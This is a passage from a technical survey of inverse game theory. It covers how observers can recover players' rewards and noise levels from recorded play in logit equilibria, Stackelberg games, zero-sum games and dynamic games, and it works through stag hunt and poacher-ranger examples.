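This is their bound for pure Nash experts with an extra factor of $\Delta_{\min}^{-4}$, which depends on the probability of the rarest action. The factor comes from dividing by $\pi_2(b\mid s)$ in Lemma 3.6. Their bound on the error of a single reward divides by both the true and the estimated probability of $b$, so it grows like $1/\Delta_{\min}^2$, and solving for the number of samples squares that factor. For the stag hunt equilibrium at 0.976, the extra factor is about 3 million.

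The exponent is a poor guide to how hard the problem is. The printed proof adds some error terms that should multiply each other, and correcting this would raise the exponent. But a different argument avoids the division altogether. Lemma 3.6 corrects the average by changing the reward against one partner action only. When matching a true reward with one from the estimated set, one can instead add the same amount to the rewards against all the partner's actions. The average then moves by exactly that amount, and the error in each reward is at most

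$$\lambda\,\big|\log\pi_1(a\mid s)-\log\hat\pi_1(a\mid s)\big|$$

plus the errors from the transitions and from the partner's frequencies. Rare actions now matter only because their logarithms are hard to estimate.

The stag hunt shows the size of this effect. After $n$ rounds, the estimate of a hunter's average gain from stag has a standard error of about

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

The table gives the number of rounds needed to bring this down to 0.05. Where there are three equilibria, the number is for the one in which the hunters mostly hunt stag.

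| $\lambda$ | Probability of stag | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.445 | 14,600 |
| 1 | 0.196 | 2,500 |
| 0.25 | 0.976 | 1,100 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 88,000 |

Hunters are hard to learn from both when they are very noisy, because their choices barely respond to the rewards, and when they are nearly rational, because they almost never make the informative mistake. A small $\lambda$ makes $\Delta_{\min}$ small, since the probability of an inferior action shrinks exponentially as $\lambda$ falls, although Freihaut and Ramponi suggest in their appendix that a small $\lambda$ keeps $\Delta_{\min}$ large.

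Noise also changes what an observer can infer from a rare action. Under exact Nash equilibrium, the hunter described earlier who goes after a hare once in a million rounds must have $x=0$. Under the logit rule, the same record gives $x=13.8\lambda$, a clear preference for stag. An observer who assumes the wrong model can be badly mistaken about the reward, however long the record is.

### A follower who makes mistakes

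The idea that mistakes reveal preferences had already produced strong results in a simpler setting. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy, possibly a random one, and a follower sees that strategy and responds. The leader could be a website that sets prices or a ranger service that plans patrols. The leader does not know the follower's payoffs and tries to learn them from the responses. The paper's example includes an action that a rational follower would never take. The table gives the payoffs, with the leader's first.

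| | Follower plays $j_1$ | Follower plays $j_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays $i_1$** | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| **Leader plays $i_2$** | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

For the follower, $j_2$ is always better than $j_1$ by 0.1. A rational follower always plays $j_2$, so the leader should play $i_2$ and collect 1.1. The leader learns only that $j_1$ is no better than $j_2$, since the follower would make the same choice if the gap were 0.9. Wu and colleagues cite experiments with people that suggest a temperature of about 0.13 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. At that temperature, the follower plays $j_1$ in 32% of rounds. The leader can work out from this frequency that the gap is 0.1 and that $i_2$ is much worse than $i_1$, with an average payoff of about $-31$ against $+32$.

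Wu and colleagues then ask how many leader strategies are needed to learn all the follower's payoffs. Let the leader have $m$ actions and the follower $n$. Adding a constant to all the follower's payoffs for one leader action never changes the follower's behaviour, so only $m(n-1)$ payoff differences matter. The stag hunt payoffs can be shifted in the same way. If the leader knows the exact probabilities of a response, that response gives $n-1$ log-odds equations. So $m$ linearly independent strategies give exactly enough equations, however many actions the follower has.

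In the stag hunt, a partner who commits first to stag and then to hare would see a hunter with $\lambda=0.25$ choose stag with probability 0.982 and then 0.0003. Multiplying the log-odds of these probabilities by $\lambda$ gives $x=1$ and $y=-2$. This partner, the leader, gets two equations by changing its own strategy, whereas an observer of a QRE gets only one because the partner's policy is fixed at its equilibrium value. The leader also avoids the problem of multiple equilibria, because the logit response to a known strategy is always unique.

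If the leader sees only one action per round instead of the full probabilities, it needs a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{m\log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\varepsilon^2}$$

to learn the payoff differences to within an average error of $\lambda\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\rho$ is the smallest positive probability with which the follower takes any action, typically of order $1/n$. The rare action now enters only to the first power, because the number of rounds needed to estimate a logarithm to a given accuracy grows in proportion to $1/\rho$. With a perfectly rational follower, the methods of earlier work can need exponentially many rounds in the worst case, since each response reveals only which action is best.

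Wu and colleagues show that a leader who plans with accurate payoff estimates comes close to its best possible payoff against a rational follower, provided that for each follower action, some leader strategy makes that action strictly best by some margin. The example above fails this condition because no leader strategy makes $j_1$ the best response.

Their method, PURE, plays each of the leader's $m$ actions in turn, records how often the follower responds in each way, and fits the payoffs by convex optimisation. They tested it on randomly generated games with simulated followers because they could not obtain the human data from security research. In games with ten actions per player, using only ten leader strategies gave better estimates than spreading the same number of rounds over 100, 1,000 or 10,000 strategies. The estimates converged more slowly for very noisy followers and were more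 erratic for nearly rational ones, as the stag hunt calculation predicts. A variant, PURE-Exp, replaces any leader strategy that almost always draws the same response with a random mixture. It outperformed PURE against nearly rational followers, but its estimates also got worse as followers approached perfect rationality. The method assumes $\lambda$ is known, and the main tests use followers who follow the logit rule.

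Later work by Liao and colleagues applies the same logarithms to zero-sum games, where both players' choices constrain a single payoff matrix. For leader-follower games, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, let the leader choose which strategy to try next. They assume that the follower's cost function has a known form with unknown parameters. After each round, the leader re-estimates the parameters by maximum likelihood and picks the action with the highest Fisher information, which measures how sharply the follower's response depends on the parameters. The researchers prove that the estimates converge to the true values.

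In the stag hunt, the Fisher information about the average gain is $p(1-p)/\lambda^2$ per round, which is largest when the hunter is indifferent. A partner would therefore learn the most about it by hunting stag two-thirds of the time, which makes the hunter indifferent. At $\lambda=0.25$, this would bring the standard error down to 0.05 in 100 rounds, while watching the equilibrium, where $p=0.976$, would take 1,100. The partner would still have only one equation, for $2x+y$, and would need a second strategy to separate the two gains.

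These experiments can raise the leader's costs, because it has to play strategies it would not otherwise choose. Chen and colleagues propose a second method that weighs the information from an action against its cost. They prove that when both players' costs are quadratic, the leader's strategy approaches the one it would choose if it knew the follower's costs. In their simulations, a leader using this method reached that strategy faster than one that did not explore.

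## Estimating linear rewards and the noise level in zero-sum games

An observer who only watches two players in a quantal response equilibrium cannot collect more equations, as a leader can, and so has to reduce the number of unknown rewards. In a zero-sum game, both players' choices constrain a single payoff matrix. If the payoffs are also linear in a few known features, the observer only needs to estimate the weight of each feature.

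Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, explained why the features are necessary. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, the payoff matrix has $mn$ entries, but the number of equations grows only with $m+n$. Their method starts from a guess at the payoff parameters, computes the game's QRE, and adjusts the guess by gradient descent until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. Liao and colleagues found that when the payoffs are linear in the features, the observer can get the weights from a linear regression without solving the game.

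### A regression on log-frequencies

Let player 1 choose action $a$ with probability $\mu(a)$ and player 2 choose $b$ with probability $\nu(b)$. Player 1 receives $R(a,b)=\phi(a,b)\cdot\theta$ and player 2 loses the same amount. The vector $\phi(a,b)$ holds $d$ known features of the outcome, and $\theta$ holds their unknown weights. Comparing each action with the player's first action removes the normalising term from the logit rule, which leaves

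$$\sum_b\nu(b)\,[\phi(a,b)-\phi(1,b)]\cdot\theta=\lambda\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(1)},\qquad \sum_a\mu(a)\,[\phi(a,b)-\phi(a,1)]\cdot\theta=-\lambda\log\frac{\nu(b)}{\nu(1)}.$$

Player 1 gives $m-1$ equations and player 2 gives $n-1$. Stacked, they form the system $X\theta=\lambda y$, where $X$ contains averaged feature differences and $y$ the log-ratios, with the sign reversed for player 2. Liao and colleagues show that the system has exactly one solution $\theta$ if and only if $X$ has rank $d$, meaning that no feature column is a linear combination of the others. This requires $d\le m+n-2$.

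Their estimator has two steps. The observer replaces $\mu$ and $\nu$ with the recorded frequencies, and then finds the weights by least squares:

$$\hat\theta=\lambda\,(\hat X^{\top}\hat X)^{-1}\hat X^{\top}\hat y .$$

### A poacher and a ranger

Suppose a poacher and a ranger each pick one of three sites, which hold 3, 2 and 1 animals. A poacher who avoids the ranger takes every animal at the site, each worth $\theta_1$. A poacher who meets the ranger takes nothing and loses $\theta_2$. The ranger's payoff is the negative of the poacher's.

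| | Ranger at A | Ranger at B | Ranger at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poacher at A** | $-\theta_2$ | $3\theta_1$ | $3\theta_1$ |
| **Poacher at B** | $2\theta_1$ | $-\theta_2$ | $2\theta_1$ |
| **Poacher at C** | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_1$ | $-\theta_2$ |

Let the true values be $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=2$, with $\lambda=1$. If both players match the equilibrium frequencies exactly over 1,000 rounds, up to rounding to whole numbers, the poacher goes to A 354 times, B 359 times and C 287 times, and the ranger goes to A 472 times, B 338 times and C 190 times.

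Against this ranger, a poacher at A escapes 52.8% of the time and has expected reward $1.584\,\theta_1-0.472\,\theta_2$. At B, the expected reward is $1.324\,\theta_1-0.338\,\theta_2$. The difference must equal $\log(359/354)=0.014$, which gives the first equation below. The other three come from similar comparisons.

| Comparison | Equation |
|---|---|
| Poacher, B against A | $-0.260\,\theta_1+0.134\,\theta_2=0.014$ |
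| Poacher, C against A | $-0.774\,\theta_1+0.282\,\theta_2=-0.210$ |
| Ranger, B against A | $0.344\,\theta_1-0.005\,\theta_2=0.334$ |
| Ranger, C against A | $0.775\,\theta_1+0.067\,\theta_2=0.910$ |

Least squares gives $\hat\theta_1=1.00$ and $\hat\theta_2=2.01$. In a real sample of 1,000 rounds, sampling noise would give the two estimates standard errors of about 0.16 and 0.60. The cost of capture is harder to estimate because the poacher visits the three sites almost equally often. The ranger's chance of a catch is therefore nearly the same everywhere, and the cost barely appears in the ranger's equations. Reducing the standard error of $\hat\theta_2$ to 0.05 would take about 145,000 rounds.

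Liao and colleagues prove that with $N$ recorded rounds, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared error of the estimated payoff matrix is at most of order

$$\frac{m^2+n^2+(m+n)\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

The error itself therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. The constant factor omitted from the formula grows when some action is rare or when $X$ is close to losing rank, as it is for $\theta_2$ here. The proof also treats the sum of the squared features over all $mn$ outcomes as a constant. With features of a fixed size this sum grows with $mn$, so it is safer to apply the bound to the average squared error per payoff than to the total.

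They tested the estimator on a simulated game with 4 and 6 actions, two features and $\lambda=2$, using 1,000 to a million rounds with 100 repetitions each. The errors in the weights and payoff matrix fell at close to the predicted rate. The weight vector had length 1, so payoff differences were small compared with the noise and no action was likely to be very rare. Nearly rational players would be a harder test because they might never choose some actions, and an action missing from the data has a log-frequency of minus infinity.

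### When some weights stay undetermined

If the poacher also paid a fixed cost for every trip, whichever site it chose, that cost would be a third feature. It would cancel out of every comparison, leaving a column of zeros in $X$, so it could not be estimated from any record.

The equilibrium can also make the rank too low. If all three sites held the same number of animals, both players would choose every site equally often, regardless of the value of an animal or the penalty for capture. Every coefficient in the four equations and every log-ratio on the right would then be zero, so the equations could not identify the rewards, even though the same two features identify them when the sites differ.

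Liao and colleagues handle such cases with a confidence set. The observer keeps every $\theta$ that nearly solves the estimated equations and is not too large:

$$\hat\Theta=\big\{\theta:\ \|\hat X\theta-\lambda\hat y\|^2\le\kappa,\ \ \|\theta\|^2\le M\big\}.$$

The bound $M$ is necessary because the exact solutions otherwise extend to infinity along the undetermined directions. The tolerance $\kappa$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. If $\kappa$ is large enough, the set contains every feasible $\theta$ with high probability, and its Hausdorff distance from the true feasible set falls as $1/\sqrt N$. How large $\kappa$ must be depends on the true probability of the rarest action, which the observer does not know. The experiments used $\kappa = 1000/N$.

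A second simulated game had six actions per player and six features, and its equations did not determine the weights uniquely. As the data grew, the estimated weights and payoffs did not converge to the true ones, but the QRE computed from the estimated payoffs converged to the true QRE. Predicting behaviour in the same game is therefore a weak test of a reward, because every reward in the feasible set predicts the same behaviour.

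If a single estimate is needed, Liao and colleagues suggest the shortest $\theta$ that solves the equations. This is a selection rule of the kind discussed earlier. For instance, it sets the poacher's fixed trip cost to zero without any evidence that trips are free.

### Games with several states

In a Markov game, the logit equations hold in each state for the action values $Q$. Liao and colleagues consider games that last a fixed number of steps, and assume that rewards, transition probabilities and action values are all linear in the same features. For each step $h$, working backwards from the last, the observer

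1. estimates both players' policies in every state from their frequencies,
2. stacks the equations of all states and solves them for the weights of $Q_h$,
3. computes the state values $V_h$ from $Q_h$, the policies and the entropy bonuses,
4. estimates the expected value of the next state by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients,
5. subtracts this expected value, discounted, from $Q_h$ to get the reward.

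The last step solves the Bellman equation for the reward, $r_h=Q_h-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_{h+1}]$, so an error in estimating $V_{h+1}$ carries over into the estimate of $r_h$.

With $S$ states and $T$ recorded games, the distance between the estimated and true sets of feasible rewards falls as $1/\sqrt T$. For a moderate number of features, the bound is proportional to $S(m+n)/\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. The bound requires the players to reach every state at every step with at least a fixed probability. The paper also gives a version without this requirement, which fits the policies by maximum likelihood and measures the error as an average over the states the players visit. This version assumes that each player's log-probabilities are linear in a second set of known features. But in a QRE, the natural features for one player are averages over the other player's policy, which the observer does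 not know in advance.

As stated, the rank condition for a unique reward conflicts with the assumption of linear transitions. The probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1, so some fixed combination of the features must equal 1 for every state and joint action. Adding a multiple of this combination to $Q_h$ shifts all action values equally and changes nobody's behaviour, so at least one direction of the weights is always undetermined. The reward is therefore at best unique up to a constant at each step, which is harmless in a game of fixed length.

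The experiment had four states, five actions per player, six steps and two features. Averaged over the steps, the errors were as follows.

| Sample size | Error in the rewards | Error in the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

The policy error fell by a factor of 2.9, close to the 3.2 that the $1/\sqrt T$ rate implies, but the reward error fell by a factor of only 1.7 and was levelling off. The undetermined constant may be the reason. Liao and colleagues accept the large reward error because the policies match, but anyone using the rewards in a changed game would need them to be accurate.

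### Low stakes or careless players

All of these estimates assume that the observer knows $\lambda$. If $\theta$ and $\lambda$ both double, the equations $X\theta=\lambda y$ still hold. If the observer of the poacher and the ranger had assumed $\lambda=2$ instead of 1, the estimates would have doubled to 2.00 and 4.02. The observer can't tell from the record whether an animal is worth 1 and capture means a loss of 2, or whether the stakes are twice as high and the players twice as careless.

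The data do determine the ratio of the weights. Capture is as bad for the poacher as losing about two animals, whatever $\lambda$ is. We can also predict the players' choices under a new fine or a new distribution of animals without knowing the scale, as long as their noise stays the same, because those choices depend only on $\theta/\lambda$. The scale matters when the noise changes or when comparing the stakes of different players.

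Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate $\theta$ and $\lambda$ together by assuming that the observer knows the length of the weight vector, $\|\theta\|=C$. They prove that both are then unique if and only if

- $X$ has rank $d$, and
- the players do not all choose uniformly at random, so $y\neq0$.

The first condition implies the second here, because if $X$ has full rank and $\theta$ is nonzero, then $X\theta$ is nonzero, and so is $y$. Both conditions fail in the game with three equal sites.

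The estimator runs the same regression without $\lambda$, which gives an estimate of $\theta/\lambda$, and then uses the known length to separate the two:

$$\hat\theta_{LS}=(\hat X^{\top}\hat X)^{-1}\hat X^{\top}\hat y,\qquad \hat\lambda=\frac{C}{\|\hat\theta_{LS}\|},\qquad \hat\theta=\hat\lambda\,\hat\theta_{LS}.$$

For the poacher and the ranger, $\hat\theta_{LS}=(1.00,\,2.01)$, which has length 2.25. An observer who knew the true length, $\sqrt5=2.24$, would get $\hat\lambda=1.00$. One who set $C=1$ would get $\hat\lambda=0.45$ and weights of 0.45 and 0.90.

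The errors in $\hat\theta$ and $\hat\lambda$ are at most of order $\sqrt{(m+n)\log(1/\delta)/N}$. The constants in the proof contain another factor of $\sqrt{m+n}$, so the bound on the squared error grows with the number of actions about as fast as Liao and colleagues' bound. The bound for $\hat\lambda$ also contains a factor of $\lambda^2$, so estimating $\lambda$ takes much more data when the players are very noisy. In simulated games with ten actions per player, both errors fell almost exactly as $1/\sqrt N$.

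Virk and colleagues compared their estimator with the regression that takes $\lambda$ as given, using 10,000 rounds, weights of length 1 and a true $\lambda$ of 2.

| What the estimator receives | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| The true length of $\theta$, but not $\lambda$ | 0.124 |
| The true $\lambda=2$ | 0.140 |
| A wrong $\lambda=1$ | 0.503 |
| A wrong $\lambda=4$ | 1.045 |

The last two errors are expected from the scale ambiguity. When the true weight vector has length 1, assuming half the true $\lambda$ halves the estimated weights, for an error of 0.5, and assuming double the true $\lambda$ doubles them, for an error of 1. Virk and colleagues emphasise that their method does about as well as one given the true $\lambda$, but theirs is given the true length of $\theta$ instead, which an observer is no more likely to know.

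They also tested the effect of assuming the wrong length for the weight vector, in games with 20 actions per player and 8 features. The true length was 5 and the true $\lambda$ was 2, while the assumed length ranged from a tenth to ten times the true length. The estimated $\lambda$ was off by the same factor, so it ranged from about 0.2 to 20. The direction of the estimated weights necessarily stayed accurate, because the regression fixes it before $C$ enters the calculation.

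In practice it may be easier to set the scale with a single known payoff. If the observer knew that a captured poacher is fined $500, they could infer that an animal is worth about $250 to the poacher and that $\lambda$ is also about $250.

Virk and colleagues extend the method to Markov games by assuming that the length of the weight vector of $Q$ is known. This is harder to justify than assuming a known length for the rewards, because $Q$ also includes future rewards and the bonus for randomness. Their proof takes the transition probabilities as known, but in a simulation with eight states, estimating them from the data made little difference to the error in the rewards. The simulation sampled every state equally often, which would not happen in real recordings.

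### Players who are not equally noisy

So far one $\lambda$ has described both players. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2019), in *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, let it differ between players and between the stages of a game, and show that changing the payoffs cannot always reproduce the effect. For example, in a symmetric game of rock-paper-scissors where some wins are worth more than others, a careful player and a careless one use different strategies. But any change to the payoffs that keeps the game symmetric leaves both players with the same strategy.

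When each player's own equations determine the weights, the observer can check whether the players are equally noisy. In the poaching game, the poacher's two equations give weights of 1.06 and 2.15, and the ranger's give 1.00 and 2.01. These estimates differ only because the counts are rounded, so a single $\lambda$ fits both players. If the ranger were half as noisy as the poacher, the ranger's equations would give weights twice as large as the poacher's.

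The 2019 paper also estimates people's noise levels from an existing dataset of a one-player game. Four cards lay face down in two rows, and the player had to guess which row had the larger sum. A correct guess earned 60 points and a wrong one lost 50. Before guessing, the player could pay to turn over more cards. Because the payoffs were known, Ling and colleagues could fit a separate $\lambda$ for each stage, and found that it fell about tenfold from one stage to the next. It was also lower for better-educated players and for those in their mid-twenties and thirties, whom they describe as more rational.

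The scale ambiguity weakens this interpretation. The points were known, but not how much each player valued them, and a player who cares little about points makes the same choices as a careless one. Including age and education also barely improved the model's predictions. Its log-loss was 1.419 with them and 1.422 without, compared with 1.833 for random guessing.

### What the linear and zero-sum assumptions cost

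The features supply most of the detail in the recovered payoffs. In the poaching game, they turn two estimated numbers into nine payoffs and determine how each player's payoff depends on what the other does. If a feature is missing, its effect shows up in the weights of the others. Suppose walking to site A lowers the poacher's payoff by 0.1 and no feature records this. The poacher then goes to A a little less often. Because the ranger is there most often, the regression attributes this to fear of capture, and the estimated penalty for capture rises from 2 to about 2.4.

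Virk and colleagues tested the effect of a missing feature by leaving out one of five. As the data grew, the direction of the estimated weights still got closer to that of the best four-feature approximation, and the predicted behaviour stayed fairly close to the true behaviour. But they had drawn the features independently at random, so the missing one was mostly unrelated to the others. In the poaching game, leaving out the walking cost harms the estimate because the ranger also favours site A.

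A poor fit can reveal a wrong model when there are more equations than weights, as there are in the poaching game, although it does not show which assumption failed. Without features, a poor fit is impossible. Whatever the frequencies are, the payoff matrix

$$R(a,b)=\lambda\log\mu(a)-\lambda\log\nu(b)$$

satisfies every equation. An observer could therefore treat any two players as opponents in a zero-sum game, even two hunters who need each other. For the stag hunt equilibrium at $\lambda=0.25$, in which both hunters choose stag with probability 0.976, this matrix says that a hunter gains 0.929 by hunting stag whatever the partner does, and loses 0.929 whenever the partner hunts stag. In the true game, a hunter who goes after the stag gains 4 if the partner does the same instead of hunting hare.

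Without the zero-sum assumption, each player has separate weights, which must be estimated from that player's equations alone. With three actions, each player has only two equations, which are enough for two features, as the separate solutions for the poacher and the ranger show, but not for three. In a zero-sum game, the two players' four equations could still be enough for three features.

Barbara and colleagues make neither the linear nor the logit assumption, and their results suggest that an observer should decide whether the game is zero-sum before estimating anything. They found no simple way to turn an estimated set of general-sum payoffs into a good estimate of the zero-sum set. Keeping only the exactly zero-sum payoffs guarantees accuracy in just one direction of the Hausdorff distance, and allowing nearly zero-sum payoffs can make the set too large.

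## How many opponents and environments identify a reward

The regressions in the previous section need only one equilibrium because known features supply most of the payoffs. Without such features, one equilibrium does not determine even the two gains of the stag hunt, so the observer has to watch the same agent in other situations.

At $\lambda=0.25$, a hunter whose partner hunts stag 97.6% of the time gave the observer one equation, $0.976x+0.024y=0.929$. Suppose the same hunter then goes out with a partner who hunts stag half the time. The hunter now chooses stag in 11.9% of rounds. The log-odds are $-2$, and multiplying by $\lambda$ gives an average gain of $-0.5$, so

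$$0.5x+0.5y=-0.5,\qquad\text{or}\qquad x+y=-1.$$

Only $x=1$ and $y=-2$ satisfy both equations. (This assumes that the hunter knows how often each partner hunts stag. A later section covers agents who misjudge each other.)

The second partner has to behave differently enough from the first for the estimates to be precise. A partner who hunts stag with probability 0.97 gives the equation $0.97x+0.03y=0.91$, which together with the first equation still has a unique solution. But an error of 0.01 in one of the two measured gains moves the estimate of $y$ by about 1.6, enough to turn $-2$ into $-0.4$. With the half-and-half partner, the same error moves it by 0.02. To estimate $y$ with a standard error of 0.1, the observer needs about 550 rounds with each partner if the second one hunts stag half the time, and about 13 million rounds with each if the second one hunts stag 97% of the time.

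### Potential shaping and averaging

Rewards in a Markov game are ambiguous for two reasons. One is that they are averaged over the opponent's actions, which is why $x=0.95$ and $y=0$ fitted the first partner's record as well as the true gains did. A new opponent weights the rewards differently, so a change in them that cancelled out against the first opponent no longer does.

The other is potential shaping, which arises when there are several states. An environment with different transition probabilities can expose it. The walker described earlier could have a bonus of 4.5 for choosing to enter a café and a penalty of 5 for leaving it, and these cancel when $\gamma=0.9$. If the café door is locked half the time, the walker still gets 4.5 for every attempt to enter but incurs the discounted penalty only half the time, so each attempt gains 2.25 on average. A walker with the shaped reward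 would therefore try the door more often than one with the original reward, and the observer could tell the two rewards apart.

A new opponent also changes the transitions an agent faces, because $\bar P_i$ is an average over the opponent's actions. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore argue that changing the opponent can replace changing the environment, which is often harder to do.

### Two opponents with the same average reward

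Suppose that an agent plays a logit response $\mu_1$ to one opponent and $\mu_2$ to another, possibly with different discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. Theorem 4.1 in Freihaut and Ramponi's paper assumes that the agent's average reward $\bar R(s,a)$ is the same against both opponents. The equation for $\bar R$ from the section on noisy responses then holds twice with the same left-hand side. Subtracting one version from the other gives, for every action $a$,

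$$(I-\gamma_1\bar P^{1}_a)V_1-(I-\gamma_2\bar P^{2}_a)V_2=\lambda\,(\log\mu_2(a\mid\cdot)-\log\mu_1(a\mid\cdot)).$$

The unknowns are the $2|S|$ entries of $V_1$ and $V_2$. Adding $c/(1-\gamma_1)$ to every entry of $V_1$ and $c/(1-\gamma_2)$ to every entry of $V_2$ does not change the left-hand side, so the coefficient matrix has rank at most $2|S|-1$. By the theorem, the observer can recover the average reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix reaches this rank. The matrix falls short of it when there are several states, the opponent's actions do not affect the transitions and the discount factors are equal, because its two blocks are then identical and its rank is only $|S|$.

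The assumption of equal average rewards is strong. If the two opponents choose between two actions with different probabilities, the averages can be equal only if the agent's reward does not depend on the opponent's action. The hunter in the stag hunt has an average gain of 0.929 with one partner and $-0.5$ with the other, so the theorem does not apply. With more than two actions, the averages can also be equal when the reward depends on the opponent's action, but only by coincidence.

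To recover the reward itself and not only its average, Freihaut and Ramponi assume that it separates as $R(s,a,b)=R_A(s,a)+R_B(s,b)$. If the agent faces the same opponent policy under two different transition laws, the average of $R_B$ is the same and cancels. Rank $2|S|-1$ again suffices to determine the values up to a constant. The observer then knows how much more reward one of the agent's actions gives than another in every state, whatever the opponent does. The individual values of $R_B$ remain unknown because a single opponent policy determines only their average.

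Separability also rules out much of the strategic interaction between players. In the stag hunt, it would require $x=y$, so the gain from hunting stag would be the same whatever the partner did. No single-round game in which players want to match each other's actions, or to avoid matching them, has separable rewards.

### Counting environments and opponents

Economists study the same problem when they infer a firm's payoffs from its record of entering and leaving markets while its rivals do the same. They call the model a dynamic game. Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 how to convert choice probabilities into differences in value. For logit choices, this amounts to multiplying log-odds by $\lambda$. The 2007 estimators for games by Aguirregabiria and Mira and by Bajari and colleagues take the discount factor as known and assume Markov-perfect play, a Nash equilibrium in which each firm's choice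 depends only on the current state. Firms in these models make no mistakes. Their choices look random to the researcher because each firm's payoffs include private shocks, which the researcher cannot see but whose distribution is known.

Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, work in this tradition and count how much variation the observer needs. They consider one player in a game with $M$ states, whose opponents have $B$ possible joint actions. The discount factor and the distribution of the shocks are known. The player's payoffs are unrestricted but stay the same in all the situations observed. Identifying them up to a constant requires at least

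$$2\ \text{transition laws}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left\lceil\frac{MB-1}{M-1}\right\rceil\ \text{opponent policies},$$

where an opponent policy specifies how the opponents play in every state. Liu and Lin also construct cases in which these numbers are sufficient. With ten states and five opponent actions, for instance, the observer needs six policies. When there are at least as many states as opponent actions, the number is always $B+1$.

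More opponents cannot replace the second transition law. Take a shaped reward that depends on the joint action, with potential $h$:

$$h(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,h(s').$$

Averaging the shaping term over any opponent policy gives potential shaping in the induced decision problem, with the same $h$. The term therefore cannot be detected from the agent's behavior against any opponent as long as $P$ stays the same.

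More transition laws cannot replace the extra opponents either. Suppose the reward changes by $h_s(b)$, which depends on the state and the opponents' action but not on the agent's own. If the average of this change against each observed opponent is the same in every state, the agent gets the same extra amount wherever it goes, so its choices are unaffected. With $E$ opponents, $ME$ equations link the $MB$ unknown changes and $E$ unknown averages, which leaves at least $MB-(M-1)E$ free dimensions. One of them is the harmless constant, so setting the expression equal to 1 gives the formula for the number of opponent policies.

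For example, suppose two hunters move between a forest and a river. One partner hunts stag with probability 0.9 in the forest and 0.6 at the river, and another with probability 0.5 in the forest and 0.1 at the river. Now add these amounts to the hunter's reward, whatever the hunter does:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Forest** | $+0.10$ | $-0.90$ |
| **River** | $+0.32$ | $-0.48$ |

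With the first partner, the average change is 0 in both places, and with the second it is $-0.4$ in both. Neither partner gives the hunter a new reason to prefer one place, so no record of play with these two reveals the change. A third partner who hunts stag with probability 0.5 in the forest and 0.9 at the river would reveal it. The average change would then be $-0.4$ in the forest and $+0.24$ at the river, so a hunter who can influence where the pair goes next would go to the river more often.

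This change is separable in Freihaut and Ramponi's sense, which conflicts with the other half of their result. They state that two different opponent policies can also identify a separable reward if one value of $R_B$ in each state is known to be zero and a certain matrix has rank $2|S|(|B|+1)-1$. But the opponent's part of the reward enters each state's equations only as a single number, the difference between its averages under the two policies. The rank is therefore at most $3|S|$, which is always too low. Liu and Lin's formula, which also covers separable rewards, requires at least three policies when the opponent has more than one action.

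The smallest case has two states and two actions for each player, so the agent has eight unknown payoffs. Identifying them up to a constant requires equations of rank 7.

| Transition laws | Opponent policies | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any number | 6 |
| Any number | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |

Some games need more than the minimum. If the state records the players' previous actions, as is common in studies of market entry, some ambiguity about the reward can remain no matter how many opponent policies are observed. The observer doesn't always need to know the discount factor in advance, however. Liu and Lin show that small random payments to the player, different in each situation, can make it possible to identify the discount factor as well as the reward, without more opponent policies or environments.

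An observer who knows a player's payoffs up to a constant can predict its responses to any known opponent policy and transition law, but cannot measure how well off the player is in absolute terms. Predicting which equilibrium will arise requires knowing the other players' payoffs too.

### What restrictions on the payoffs save

Applied studies usually restrict payoffs, for example by assuming that a firm's profit depends on the number of competitors but not on which ones they are. The payoff is then a linear combination of $K$ known features of the opponents' actions, with free coefficients for every state and own action. The number of opponent policies needed for identification falls to $\lceil (MK-1)/(M-1)\rceil$, with $K$ in place of $B$.

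If $K$ is smaller than $B$, a single transition law can also be enough, provided that the observer sees more opponent policies. Potential shaping usually makes the reward depend on the opponents' actions in ways that the features cannot express, so restricting the reward to these features rules it out. When the payoff does not depend on the opponents ($K=1$), the observer needs either two transition laws and one opponent policy or one transition law and two opponent policies. Theorem 4.1 covers the second combination.

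The table shows the number of policies needed for a player with five rivals, each of whom either enters a market or stays out, in a game with 32 states and two transition laws. The last two columns concern precision.

| How the payoff depends on the rivals | Features $K$ | Opponent policies needed | Degree $d$ | Extra data if policies are ten times more alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |
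| Through the number who enter | 2 | 3 | 1 | 100 times |
| Through a separate effect for each rival | 6 | 7 | 1 | 100 times |
| Through effects of each rival and each pair | 16 | 17 | 2 | 10,000 times |
| Without restriction | 32 | 33 | 5 | 10 billion times |

### Opponents who are too much alike

These counts do not depend on how different the opponent policies are. Three policies with probabilities 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can identify the payoffs in principle, just as partners who hunt stag with probabilities 0.976 and 0.97 identify $x$ and $y$. Liu and Lin's main result bounds how little information such policies carry. Let $\eta$ be the largest distance of any observed opponent policy from a common baseline. Let $\sigma$ measure how strongly the payoff combination that is hardest to detect affects the player's choices. If the design identifies the payoffs at all, then

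$$\sigma\le\kappa\,\eta^{d},$$

where $d$ is the largest number of rivals whose actions affect the payoff jointly. The constant $\kappa$ depends on the game but not on the number of transition laws or opponent policies, so adding environments does not help if the opponents always behave in nearly the same way.

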